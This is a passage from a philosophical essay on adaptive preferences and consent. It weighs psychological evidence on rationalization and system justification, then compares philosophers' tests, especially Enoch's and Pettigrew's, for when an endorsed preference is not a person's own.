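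This differs from Lukacs's method, because the women's actual experiences and judgments are the evidence. An aid worker who told the hungry woman that she was oppressed would have to guess at her reasons. If the woman talked to her neighbours, she might learn that they also go hungry and privately resent it, or that they fear what their mothers-in-law would say, and she could then ask herself whether she felt the same. Outsiders can still help start such conversations, as a government programme did for the women Nussbaum described in Andhra Pradesh.

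An obvious weakness of the method is that the women judging the custom grew up under it. They may also pressure one another, and those who come to the meetings may be unusually dissatisfied. Haslanger's requirement of outside evidence helps with factual claims, such as who eats what, but helps less with disagreements about what a good wife owes her family. She admits that her argument is seriously incomplete until she can say what makes such an inquiry objective.

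The mosque lessons in Cairo met some of the same conditions. Women gathered among themselves, discussed how to live and came to see their lives differently, but they became more committed to the tradition. Haslanger follows other feminists in counting consciousness raising as successful only if it produces a justified critique. By that definition, a group that finds nothing wrong with a practice has not succeeded, even if its members compared their experiences honestly and checked the facts. A finding reached that way should surely count in favour of their consent, provided that a dissenter could have spoken safely. It is doubtful that the Utah protest meetings of 1870 met that condition.

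## How good is the evidence that people adapt their wants and values to their circumstances?

Elster's fox turns against grapes once he can't have them. Psychologists have found a similar tendency in people, who rate things more favourably when they expect them or already have them, though the shift is often small. They have had much less success confirming the bolder claim that the people a society treats worst are its keenest defenders.

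### Elections, bans and tuition fees

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) describe a survey of 288 people in California in the week before the November 2000 US presidential election. Each questionnaire began with an invented forecast, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections to within a percentage point. The five versions ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's election would be for them.

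Republicans rated Bush lower when he seemed likely to lose, which is the sour-grapes effect. They also rated Gore higher when he seemed likely to win, which Kay and colleagues call a "sweet lemon". Democrats also rated Gore lower when he seemed likely to lose, but their tendency to rate Bush higher when he seemed likely to win was too weak to be statistically reliable. People with no party showed no clear shift in either direction, though they should have if people simply liked winners. The researchers conclude that people rationalize only outcomes they care about.

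The shifts were small compared with the effect of party loyalty. The published statistics imply that, with the other factors set aside, the forecast explained about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings of Bush and party explained about 42 per cent.

In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. Some read about a very large rise or cut, and others about a very small one. Students thought a large rise less bad when it was likely, and a large cut less good when it was unlikely. The likelihood of small changes made no difference. In every condition, students on average preferred a cut to a rise, so they did not reverse a ranking as the fox does when he puts grapes below strawberries.

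The researchers assigned the forecasts at random, so the forecasts probably caused these differences. It is less clear that they did so through rationalization. A student who hears that the trustees expect a large rise, given "Stanford's current economic situation", might infer that the university badly needs the money, and so learn a reason to mind the rise less. The researchers recorded only ratings, and they admit that their methods reveal little about the mental process that produced those ratings.

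In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin studied real changes instead of forecasts, testing whether people rationalize a change more once it takes effect than while they are waiting for it. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 San Francisco residents just before a ban on plastic water bottles took effect and 50 others the week after. The second group viewed the ban more favourably, but the samples were so small that the result is weak evidence by itself.

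Her study of smokers in Ontario is more revealing. The province was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and the smokers estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. Laurin asked 127 of them again two days before the ban and 121 two days after it began. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, those who answered before the ban gave roughly the same estimates as they had originally. Those who answered afterwards said they had smoked less in the banned places than they had first reported. The ban can't have changed how much they used to smoke, so they seem to have adjusted their memories to make the ban feel less of a burden. In Elster's terms, that is a change in how they saw their situation, not necessarily in what they wanted.

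Laurin's largest study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. She surveyed them in early December, in mid-January and in the three days after the ceremony. After the inauguration, participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about Trump as to have become more negative, though this figure doesn't show how much their views changed. The shift also appeared among people who said they had learned nothing new about Trump and among those who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. That makes learning a less likely explanation here than in the tuition experiment, but this inference assumes that people knew what had influenced them.

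People don't always come to approve of a result they dislike. *Ethics Versus Success?* surveyed supporters of both candidates before and after the 2016 election. Hillary Clinton's supporters became less tolerant of a leader having a criminal past and came to want a stricter election process. In *The American dream*, a study of how people felt before and after an election night, Democrats grew gloomier about the future as Republicans grew more hopeful. These studies measured standards and mood, so they don't contradict Laurin's. A Clinton supporter could think slightly better of Trump by late January and still want tougher rules for candidates. The studies do show that someone can accept an outcome without giving up the values that made it seem bad.

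### Do choices change preferences or reveal them?

Much of the older evidence for rationalization comes from a kind of experiment Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this to mean that choosing changes what people like, because people want to feel they chose well.

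Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose a woman's real liking for a toaster is 7 out of 10 and for a lamp is 5, but because ratings are imprecise, she first gives both a 6. Offered one of them, she takes the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again, more accurately, she gives the toaster 7 and the lamp 5. The gap between her ratings has grown from 0 to 2, which looks like an effect of choosing, but her choice reflected a preference she already had and that her first ratings didn't show.

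One way to correct for this is to have a comparison group give both sets of ratings before they choose. Any growth in the gap for this group must come from imprecise ratings, since the choice hasn't happened yet. Researchers can then check whether the gap grows more for people who make their choice after the first rating and before the second. Another way is to mislead people about which item they chose. If they then prefer the item they wrongly believe they chose, their original preference can't be the reason.

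When Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined the results of these corrected experiments in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, choosing still seemed to have an effect. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, also found that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect as stated, although part of the result can be saved. Chen and Risen's criticism is still a good reason to distrust the size of the effect in the older experiments, which will have mixed real changes in preference with imprecise ratings.

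Kay and colleagues' experiments don't have this flaw, because the participants did not choose their forecasts. But the flaw can easily affect judgments about consent. If a woman marries into a strict religious community and later praises its way of life, an outsider may conclude that the marriage changed her values, when she may have married into the community because she already held them.

### Do the disadvantaged defend the system most?

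In 1994 the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory, the idea that people are motivated to see their society as fair, even when it treats them badly. Researchers usually measure this by asking whether people agree with statements such as "In general, I find society to be fair".

The theory's boldest prediction is that disadvantaged people will sometimes defend the system more than privileged people do. Jost and his co-authors argued for it in *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance* (2003). A rich man can think well of both himself and his society without tension, but a poor man who thinks well of himself has to explain why his society gives him so little. He can ease the discomfort by deciding that the system is fair. If this were the usual response, it would be a strong reason to distrust the consent of the poor.

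Large surveys mostly don't support the idea that disadvantaged people are more likely to see the social system as legitimate. Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, analysed data on 151,794 people from American surveys and the World Values Survey. On average, disadvantaged people saw the system as less legitimate than others did, or about as legitimate.

In *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* (2020), Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues questioned 12,788 people in 30 countries. People who placed themselves at the top of a ten-rung social ladder scored higher on perceived legitimacy than those at the bottom, by about 15 per cent of the scale. The researchers tested eight factors that might reverse the pattern, including high inequality, extensive civil liberties and low self-esteem. Some weakened it, but none reversed it. Most of the samples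 were university students, so the study is weaker evidence about people who are very poor.

*A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification* (Valdes, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used broader samples, with 24,009 people in 42 countries. Earlier studies that supported the theory had nearly always measured status by income or education rather than by people's own sense of rank. But the study found that people with higher incomes and more education also justified the system slightly more. People on the left and the right both defended it more when the party they favoured was in power, which suggests that much of what the scale measures is ordinary self-interest.

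A minority of people may fit the theory even if the average does not. Kesberg, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Finding (dis-)advantaged system justifiers*, therefore looked for groups of people with different patterns of attitudes. Of 5,157 people in four European countries, 24 per cent belonged to a group whose attitudes were consistent with the theory. A critic who met a poor person defending the system would still need evidence about that person.

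Some of the theory's experiments have also failed to replicate. In a typical one, researchers make people feel that their society is under threat and see whether they defend it, for example by blaming the poor for being poor. In *A Replication of System‐Threat Paradigm in Japan*, Kakimoto, Tsukamura and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments, publishing their plans in advance, and found none of the effects that Kay and others reported in *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* (2005). In two earlier Japanese studies, Kakimoto (2025) found that the threat made no difference to how people judged the poor. Two attempts to replicate *Loving Those Who Justify Inequality* have also failed. Japan may differ from North America, but the earlier failures make that a less convincing explanation.

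A recent, more favourable result comes from Valdes's Massey University doctoral thesis, *Across borders and time*, which followed New Zealanders through the 2023 general election. Winners and losers mostly judged the system according to their interests. But among disadvantaged people whose side had lost, a sense that the system was under threat explained continued support for it better than hope for the future did. This suggests that at least some people are sometimes motivated to defend the system. An initial analysis also suggested that believing in the system makes people more satisfied with their lives, but the effect disappeared under a more rigorous method.

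Support for a system can also rise because the system has improved. PsyPost's *When equality rises egalitarians start defending the establishment* describes surveys of 43,924 New Zealand women between 2009 and 2023. As the country's gender equality score rose, women who opposed group hierarchies became more willing to defend the political system. These women may have noticed that things were getting better, though a researcher who saw only their growing approval might suspect false consciousness. Other things also changed over those fourteen years, including which party was in government.

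These findings fit James Scott's view that the ruled are often less convinced than they seem. They don't settle whether the same is true within families, because the surveys were about national institutions. The hungry woman in Enoch's example might think her marriage is fair even if she thinks her government is corrupt.

### When the law changes first

Same-sex marriage is a useful test because the law changed on known dates and attitudes towards it were deeply held. In *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (2019), Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues analysed about a million responses that Americans gave over twelve years. The responses came from direct questions about feelings towards gay people and from a timed sorting task that measured attitudes people might not admit to. Bias was already falling before states legalized same-sex marriage,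 and it fell faster afterwards.

In states that had not passed their own same-sex marriage law, however, antigay bias rose after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. This rise would be hard to explain if people always came to like what they were stuck with. Psychologists call this kind of response reactance, in which people resist a restriction because they feel someone is forcing it on them.

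Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the ruling. Afterwards, people thought that other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own opinions had not changed. In an experiment Tankard and Paluck ran before the ruling, telling people that a favourable decision was likely shifted both their own attitudes and their sense of what others thought. The forecast's effect on personal opinion, which resembles what Kay and colleagues found, did not appear after the actual ruling.

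The two studies are compatible. Tankard and Paluck followed the same people for months, while Ofosu and colleagues compared different people over years. A court ruling might immediately change what people think their neighbours believe, and their own beliefs might follow slowly. The law also may not have been the cause, since the states that legalized early may have been those where opinion was already about to move quickly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that Americans' support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, and that attitudes shifted less after the marriage ruling, so the effect of a ruling seems to vary with the issue.

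Suppose a man opposed same-sex marriage until his state allowed it, and now supports it. He may have tired of objecting to something he couldn't prevent, much like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. He may have gone along with his friends, who approved. Or he may have got to know a married same-sex couple next door and realised that his fears about such families were false. His survey answers would be the same in each case, so the studies can show that attitudes changed when the law did, but not whether his judgment got better or worse.

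When a shift depends on a belief about facts, researchers can sometimes check it against a record. Laurin could compare the Ontario smokers' later estimate with the one they had given earlier. There is no such record of what marriage ought to be, but researchers could still ask the man which of his beliefs had changed and check whether the new ones were true. They could also ask whether he would keep his new view if the law changed back, as in Elster's test of sending the labourer back to the farm.

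Many people regard the growing acceptance of same-sex marriage as moral progress. If an endorsement lost its authority whenever a change in the available options had helped produce it, the support of this man and many others like him would have no authority. The same rule would discount opponents' views too, since those were probably shaped in part by growing up where the law allowed only one kind of marriage.

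### Disabled people's testimony

Many non-disabled people assume that a serious disability makes life much worse. In *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care* (Iezzoni et al., 2021), 82 per cent of the American doctors surveyed thought people with significant disabilities had a worse quality of life than others. Disabled people are often more positive about their own lives. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999), and 54 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

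A sceptic might reply that these people have adapted, like the deprived people Sen described who learn to take pleasure in small mercies. Later studies that tracked individuals over time suggest that adaptation has limits. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas 2007) used national surveys from Germany and Britain that interviewed people before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered very little. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee 2008) found more recovery in British data, roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the initial drop.

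These results make the sceptic's explanation less convincing. If people could adapt to almost anything, a disabled person's report of a good life would be weak evidence that it was good. Since many people apparently don't adapt fully, those who say their lives are good may be saying so because it is true. The results also suggest that becoming disabled makes many people less satisfied for years. They don't show how much of this comes from the impairment and how much from losing a job, living in an inaccessible home or being treated badly. They also provide little evidence about people who were born disabled and have no earlier life without disability to compare.

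Many disabled people say that they are glad to be as they are. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016), that dismissing this testimony as adaptive begs the question, because it assumes that disability is a bad thing to have to adapt to, which is what these people deny. Without that assumption, their contentment needs no special explanation. Barnes holds that being disabled is a way of being different that does not, by itself, make a person worse off. A gay man who is happy to be gay may have grown up in a society that made his life harder, but few people would now say that he had merely lowered his expectations.

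A critic can avoid arguing in a circle by offering evidence that doesn't depend on the testimony, such as chronic pain or a shorter life. Barnes can accept that a disability often has bad effects, since a person can dislike some consequences of a trait without being worse off overall for having it. The critic would then have to show that the bad effects outweigh whatever the disabled person values about her life, and that person is in a better position to judge this than a doctor who has never lived with the disability. Someone who became disabled as an adult has lived both with and without the disability, which on Mill's and Elster's reasoning ought to make her a better judge than the doctor or someone disabled from birth.

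Barnes's argument, that critics call a preference adaptive only because they already disapprove of how the person lives, does not apply to the woman who goes hungry. There is good evidence that hunger harms the body whatever the hungry person thinks of it, so her critics need not assume the point in dispute. Disabled people's testimony also differs from resignation, since many who are content with their bodies complain loudly about stairs, employers and benefit offices. If they had simply learned to want less, they would probably have stopped complaining about those as well.

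## What would make an endorsed preference less than a person's own?

Circumstances help to shape everyone's preferences, so a critic who says that an endorsed preference is not really a person's own has to explain what sets it apart. Philosophers use the term "autonomy deficit" for the degree to which a preference, choice or act of consent falls short of being the person's own. They have proposed several tests for it, but most have trouble with the case of a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need.

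### Wanting to want it

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt as saying that this addict can meaningfully say he is moved by "a force other than his own". A willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. Frankfurt contrasted both men with a "wanton", who has conflicting desires but no preference about which wins.

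A preference seems to be a person's own if she wants to have it and wants it to guide what she does. This test explains why an unwilling addict's craving feels foreign to him even though it comes from his own body.

The hungry woman passes this test, because she approves of her preference and may approve of approving of it. Pettigrew explains how the gay man in a religious community could come to have such higher-order approval. After coming to prefer women, he may come to prefer being a man who prefers women, because the community accepts no other kind of man, and his preferences at higher levels can adapt in the same way. A follower of Frankfurt might reply that if nothing in the hungry woman objects to her preference, there is no self for it to be foreign to. Enoch finds this reply depressing, since it implies that she has no deficit precisely because her oppression has succeeded completely.

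Another problem comes from Marilyn Friedman's example of an obedient wife, whose wish not to wash the dishes may be more her own than her higher-order desire to be obedient. Colburn objects that Frankfurt's approach doesn't explain why higher-order desires should have authority over lower-order ones.

### Learning where it came from

We could instead ask whether the person would keep the preference if she knew how she had acquired it. John Christman proposed a test of this kind in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), and Mele sets out its three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). First, the person did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

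Christman's later version of the test, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, depends on how a person would regard the trait now, in light of its history. Suppose a revolutionary is devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, and she has forgotten this. If she would disown her devotion on learning of it, she is not autonomous with respect to that devotion. Autonomy does not require her to approve of the history itself. A man can think his parents were too strict and still accept the person he became.

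The hungry woman might hear the whole history of her preference and feel grateful to her mother. Christman doesn't count reflection distorted by drugs, torture, intimidation or an education that severely limits people's chances to raise questions, and this may rule out her endorsement. But every upbringing discourages some questions, and it is hard to say which limits are too severe without a view of what adults owe to children. If the test is strict enough to rule out her endorsement, it probably relies on a moral premise after all.

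Enoch thinks Christman comes close to accepting that a deeply oppressed person can be fully autonomous. Christman avoids moral premises because he holds that a government is legitimate only if autonomous citizens can endorse its principles, and these citizens disagree about what is valuable. If autonomy required the right values, the people who set the standard could disqualify anyone who disagreed with them.

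Reflection can also mislead people. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who breaks into cold sweats at the thought of losing his cousin Sue. When Jude reflects, he remembers that he is married and decides he feels only a friend's concern for her. His love for Sue would therefore fail a test that relied on his reflection, even though it is the feeling that is most his own.

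### Hidden influence

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge that what she pursues is valuable, and her reflection must be independent. He argues that her reflection is not independent if her preference is explained by a covert influence, meaning one that is necessarily hidden from her. The fox's preference in the fable of the sour grapes is suspect because it has this kind of explanation.

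His main example, which he takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. A customer leaves her seat wanting ice cream and thinks she simply likes the taste. If the manager tells her about the adverts, she may find her own reasons for wanting ice cream, or she may come to see the craving as an intrusion. Either way, she no longer sincerely holds a preference that the adverts alone explain.

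Colburn supports this by comparing how people explain their own commitments with how others explain them. A friend explaining why Colburn plays the harp will probably give the same reason he does, that playing it well is worthwhile. But if a woman says she joined a cult because she saw the light, an observer who knows that its leaders brainwashed her will not give that as her reason for joining.

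But the influence on the hungry woman need not be covert. She may say that she puts the men first because her mother taught her to, and that her mother was right. Her upbringing can still explain her preference after she has said this. The test would disqualify her preference if she were really acting from a fear she couldn't admit to herself, but people often teach and defend oppressive customs openly.

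Coercion isn't usually hidden, so a full account of independence must cover more than covert influence. It could list coercion, manipulation and hypnosis. Enoch objects that such a list needs an explanation of what its items have in common, and he doubts that anyone can define coercion or manipulation without moral ideas. The usual definition of coercion supports his doubt, because it refers to how well off the victim ought to be.

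### Full information

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a sick traveller called Lonnie craves milk because he doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

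Brandt and Railton mainly wanted to explain which desires are rational and what is good for a person, but their tests can also be used to question a preference's authority. The tests work well for Lonnie and for the patient whose surgeon lied to him, but less well for the hungry woman, who already has the facts. Brandt accepted that a desire too deeply rooted for any amount of information to remove would count as rational, and hers may be that deeply rooted.

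Susan Babbitt made a related objection using the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who always puts her husband's wishes first and is proud of it. Babbitt argued that the wife has the facts but lacks a sense that her own interests matter, and that she may be able to gain it only by living differently for a while.

Even if an experience that changes how a woman sees herself counts as information, different experiences could change her in different ways. She might become more assertive after a year of economic independence, or more deferential after a year in a strict religious order. We can't say which would enlighten her without some idea of how she ought to see herself.

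Anita Superson supplies that idea in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005), adding the requirement that the person appreciate her own equal worth. The hungry woman would fail this requirement if she believes that men deserve more food because they are men. As Enoch notes, Superson insists that the requirement is one of rationality, not morality. But anyone who applies it must already accept that men and women have equal worth, which some defenders of the custom deny.

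### What the preference is for

A simpler approach is to look at what the person prefers. On this view, the hungry woman's preference is not her own because it is so bad for her and so unfair. Enoch agrees that her preference is not her own but thinks this is the wrong reason.

He thinks that a woman who goes hungry out of pure love, where no custom requires it, may be choosing unwisely but is still making her own choice. Conversely, if officials drug and threaten a bigot until he becomes tolerant, his new preference is better than his old one but even less his own.

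Pettigrew gives a milder example from Virginia Woolf, who described a phantom she called "the Angel in the House". The Angel takes the leg if there is chicken and sits in the draught if there is one. If a man in a fairly equal society came to live this way after careful reflection, people might think him odd and rather admirable, so the trouble with the Angel's preferences seems to be how she acquired them.

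The content of a preference can still be useful evidence. When someone wants something very harmful to herself, we have more reason to find out how she came to want it.

### What else was open to her

Rosa Terlazzo proposed in 2016 that we judge a person's options rather than what the person ends up preferring. On her account, a preference is someone's own if they have thought about it and kept it while they had valuable alternatives, even if what they choose is worthless. Enoch adopts the general idea of using moral standards to assess how a preference formed, and credits it to Terlazzo.

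Under this test, the hungry woman's preference is less than her own if she has never had the chance of a more equal life, but the preference of the woman who goes hungry from love still counts as hers. But having good options doesn't protect people from every kind of interference. Enoch considers a version of the would-be composer case in which someone has lied to her about her musical prospects. Her options were good, since she could still have become a philosopher, a lawyer or a doctor, but the lie helped to produce her preference for philosophy.

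The test may also be too strict about people with few options. A girl might grow up on a remote island where, through no one's fault, fishing is the only way to make a living, and come to love fishing. Terlazzo could say her preference is less autonomous than it might have been, but it seems harsh to say it isn't hers. The test also requires someone to decide which alternatives are valuable and whether the person could seriously imagine choosing them.

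### Enoch's criterion

Enoch judges the history of a preference morally. On his criterion, a preference has an autonomy deficit if unjust conditions shaped it in the appropriate way and those conditions violated the rights or entitlements of the person who has it. Endorsing the preference does not remove the deficit, and may only show how deep the oppression goes. He means the criterion to cover values and principles too.

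His reason is that a woman who acts on a preference caused by other people's wrongs is not the author of that part of her life. He compares her to a pawn in someone else's game. He admits that he can't say precisely what authoring a life means and that he is relying on the strength of the intuition.

The original fox's preference has no deficit on this criterion, because nobody wronged him. Enoch then imagines that the fox was entitled to grapes within his reach, and that Aesop took them because he needed a story. If this fox turns against grapes, his new preference has a deficit.

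Enoch includes the words "in the appropriate way" because of another case. A kidnapper locks a man in a room for years with a piano and not much else. The man comes to love playing, and still loves it after he is free. The kidnapping was a serious injustice that helped cause his love of the piano, but Enoch doesn't think it makes that love any less his own. He suggests that an injustice makes a preference less a person's own only if it is more than incidental to how the preference forms, and admits that he can't say exactly what this means.

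The fact that the man would have come to love the piano just as much in a lawful quarantine can't fully explain why the kidnapping would be incidental. The fox would have turned against the grapes just as readily if a storm had destroyed them, yet Enoch thinks Aesop's theft makes a difference.

A better explanation may be that the preference has to concern what the person was wrongly denied. Aesop's fox came to think less of the grapes he couldn't have. The kidnapped man lost his freedom but did not come to value it less. If he had come to prefer the locked room to the outside world, that preference would be suspect. The hungry woman also fits this explanation, because her community denies her a fair share of food and she has come to prefer having less.

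Autonomy deficits come in degrees. According to Enoch, a deficit is larger when the injustice is more serious and when it plays a larger part, relative to other causes, in producing the preference. A girl whose family beats her for asking for food has suffered a worse wrong than one whose aunts tease her for eating heartily. But the beatings might hardly affect what the first girl wants, while the teasing might completely change what the second girl wants. Enoch gives no rule for weighing the two factors, so it is unclear which girl's preference has the larger deficit. He also thinks a preference may be autonomous if an innocent cause, such as love, would have been enough to produce it without the injustice.

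On his view, injustice is only one source of deficits. A preference may also fall short because it rests on a false belief or because the person's higher desires oppose it. Someone whom hardship has taught to want very little has a deficit if the hardship was unjust or if they resent wanting so little, but may have none otherwise.

A person can also make such a preference her own later. Enoch suggests that she may have to understand that injustice shaped it and then endorse it knowing this. Her reasons for endorsing it must not themselves suffer from a deficit. If the hungry woman learns how the custom formed her preference and still approves of the preference, she seems to have met the demand for understanding. But her standards of approval may come from the same custom. She would need some standards that the injustice hadn't shaped, and it is hard to know whether she has them.

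On a broad theory of injustice, most people's preferences would be somewhat lacking in autonomy. Enoch finds this sad but believable, and says it is a worry about politics rather than about his theory. He adds that calling a preference less than autonomous doesn't insult the person, since the fault lies in her situation. It also doesn't settle whether anyone may interfere.

### Good preferences from bad conditions

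Pettigrew argues that injustice can produce preferences that are fully a person's own. He describes a gay man in a violently homophobic society who prides himself on solving his problems alone. The man realises that he can't stop the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. Over time, working with them becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now choose to defeat homophobia with his friends even if he could do it alone. His preference is adaptive and oppression produced it, so it seems to have a deficit on Enoch's criterion, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that it has one.

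Enoch could reply that oppression did not produce this preference in the appropriate way. The man had a right to live without attacks, but he had no right to end them by himself. No one wrongly took from him the thing he has come to care less about, so he resembles the pianist more than the fox whom Aesop robbed. Enoch could also say that the man has made the preference his own, since he always knew why he joined the group.

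Pettigrew also imagines a society that never corrects boys, because it believes men have an innate moral wisdom. It raises girls much as many good parents raise children today, giving them plenty of freedom but criticizing them when they are selfish or cruel. The women turn out well and the men badly. The society's injustice toward women shaped their values, yet Pettigrew doubts that these values lack autonomy.

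Enoch could reply here that the society wrongs girls by thinking them morally inferior to boys, but not by correcting them when they are cruel, because no child has a right to grow up without correction. He could also accept a small deficit, since he already thinks that people can acquire good values by unjust means. Both replies require a fairly detailed view of what the society owes its girls.

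Pettigrew has since suggested that the mechanism by which a preference forms matters. An essay on the Blog of the APA, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of unjust pressure from society and a partner. Raising the child forces Holt to pay attention to it, and imaginative play that once seemed dull comes to seem like a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective.

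Pettigrew contrasts Holt with someone who becomes extremely unselfish because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. If she really has the preferences they demand, she won't slip up and be punished again. He also describes a person who grows up hearing everywhere that only productive lives have value, and so agrees to dangerous surgery in order to keep working. Pettigrew argues that threats leave people little room to decide what to prefer, and that one-sided information leaves them without the resources to decide well. Holt had no choice about spending time with the child, but could still judge what that time was like.

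This explains the activist well, since he came to value collective work by doing it. It is harder to apply to people whose minds we can't see. Holt may have paid attention and found something valuable, or may have come to like what had become unavoidable, as the participants in Kay and colleagues' experiments seem to have done. A parent would probably describe both changes the same way. Attention also doesn't guarantee independence, because members of a cult may study its teachings for hours every day.

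### Does the criterion go in a circle?

Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's criterion may be circular. Pettigrew imagines a society where the roles open to women involve caring for others and the roles open to men reward self-interest. Women grow up moderately unselfish and men moderately self-centred. Neither set of preferences is bad in itself, and everyone gets a role that suits them.

To decide whether this society is oppressive, we might ask whether it satisfies people's preferences. It does, but that counts for little if the preferences themselves have a deficit. On Enoch's criterion, whether they have one depends on whether the society is unjust, so we can't answer either question without first answering the other. Pettigrew stresses that there may be no fact to discover, not just one that we might fail to discover.

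Enoch anticipates part of this, saying that the injustice that explains a deficit must not consist in that same attack on the person's autonomy, although it can be an earlier attack. He could add that societies can also be unjust in ways that have nothing to do with satisfying preferences, and that these injustices would break the circle. If a girl in Pettigrew's society applied to be an engineer and the college turned her away because of her sex, it would wrong her whether or not other girls wanted to apply.

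The objection still applies to a gentler society. Suppose every role is legally open to everyone, nobody is punished for choosing an unusual one, and parents simply praise girls for kindness and boys for ambition. If there is any injustice, it is in how the parents shape children's preferences. Enoch can't explain what is wrong with this shaping by pointing to the deficit it causes, so he needs an independent reason for calling it unjust.

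A talk listed in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* offers a possible reason. It locates the injustice in some groups' disproportionate influence over how adaptive preferences form, and compares these groups to a benevolent monarch who prevents citizens from dominating one another but dominates them herself. We could investigate who has this influence before deciding whether the preferences are defective. If men ran the schools and wrote the stories that children heard, that would be some evidence of injustice. But we would still need to say how much influence is too much, since parents always influence their children far more than their children influence them.

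### The tests compared

The table applies the tests to five people. It assumes that the cinema customer would disown her craving if she learned about the adverts, and that the cinema wronged her by showing them. The woman who follows custom knows that her upbringing produced her preference and approves of both. Nobody wronged the addict, so he passes the test of injustice. He would still have a deficit on Enoch's wider view, because his higher desires oppose his craving.

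| Is the preference the person's own? | Unwilling addict | Cinema customer | Woman who goes hungry by custom | Woman who goes hungry from love | Gay activist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to have it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She would keep it if she knew its history | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She finds it valuable and no covert influence explains it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
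| She would keep it if fully informed | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its content is not seriously bad | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| She kept it while she had valuable alternatives | No | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Injustice towards her did not shape it | Yes | No | No | Yes | Disputed |

The first four tests are meant to avoid moral premises, and the woman who goes hungry by custom passes all of them. They depend on her desires, her knowledge or how she would react to learning more, and a thorough enough upbringing can shape all of these. She fails the last three because they compare her situation with a standard that doesn't come from her. That standard may be a view of what is good for people, of which options are worth having, or of what she is entitled to.

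Someone who says that a woman's preference is not her own therefore has to defend at least part of a theory of justice or of the good. Enoch thinks clear cases of injustice will often be enough. People who disagree about a great deal can agree that a family wrongs a girl by beating her when she asks for food. They will find it much harder to agree on whether a family wrongs her if it never threatens her and only praises her for eating last.

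## If consent is defective, does anyone gain the right to override it?

Suppose the woman who goes hungry by custom has an autonomy deficit. Injustice has taught her to prefer less food, and nothing she says in defence of this preference can repair the deficit. Enoch's criterion supports this diagnosis, but he denies it follows that a neighbour may make her eat.

### What a deficit removes

When someone makes a poor choice, part of the reason to leave her alone is usually that the choice expresses her own deep commitments. Enoch thinks this reason weakens as the deficit grows and may disappear. He admits this conclusion is harsh and in a way dangerous. But a deficit that weakens or removes this reason against interfering doesn't give anyone a reason to interfere. If an unjust upbringing taught a woman to prefer needlework to carpentry, her preference may have a deficit, but nobody has any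 reason to take away her needles. The hungry woman's health does give others a reason to act, and would do so even if she had freely chosen to go hungry.

Enoch supports this by comparing interference with help. We often have reason to help a friend with an ill-conceived project because it is part of the life he is making for himself. If he wants it only because others have treated him unjustly, Enoch thinks we have less reason to help, and perhaps none. So a deficit can affect how far we should respect a choice. Enoch accepts that this doesn't prove the deficit also weakens the reason not to interfere. Padlocking a friend's shop does something to him in a way that refusing to lend him money for a bad business does not.

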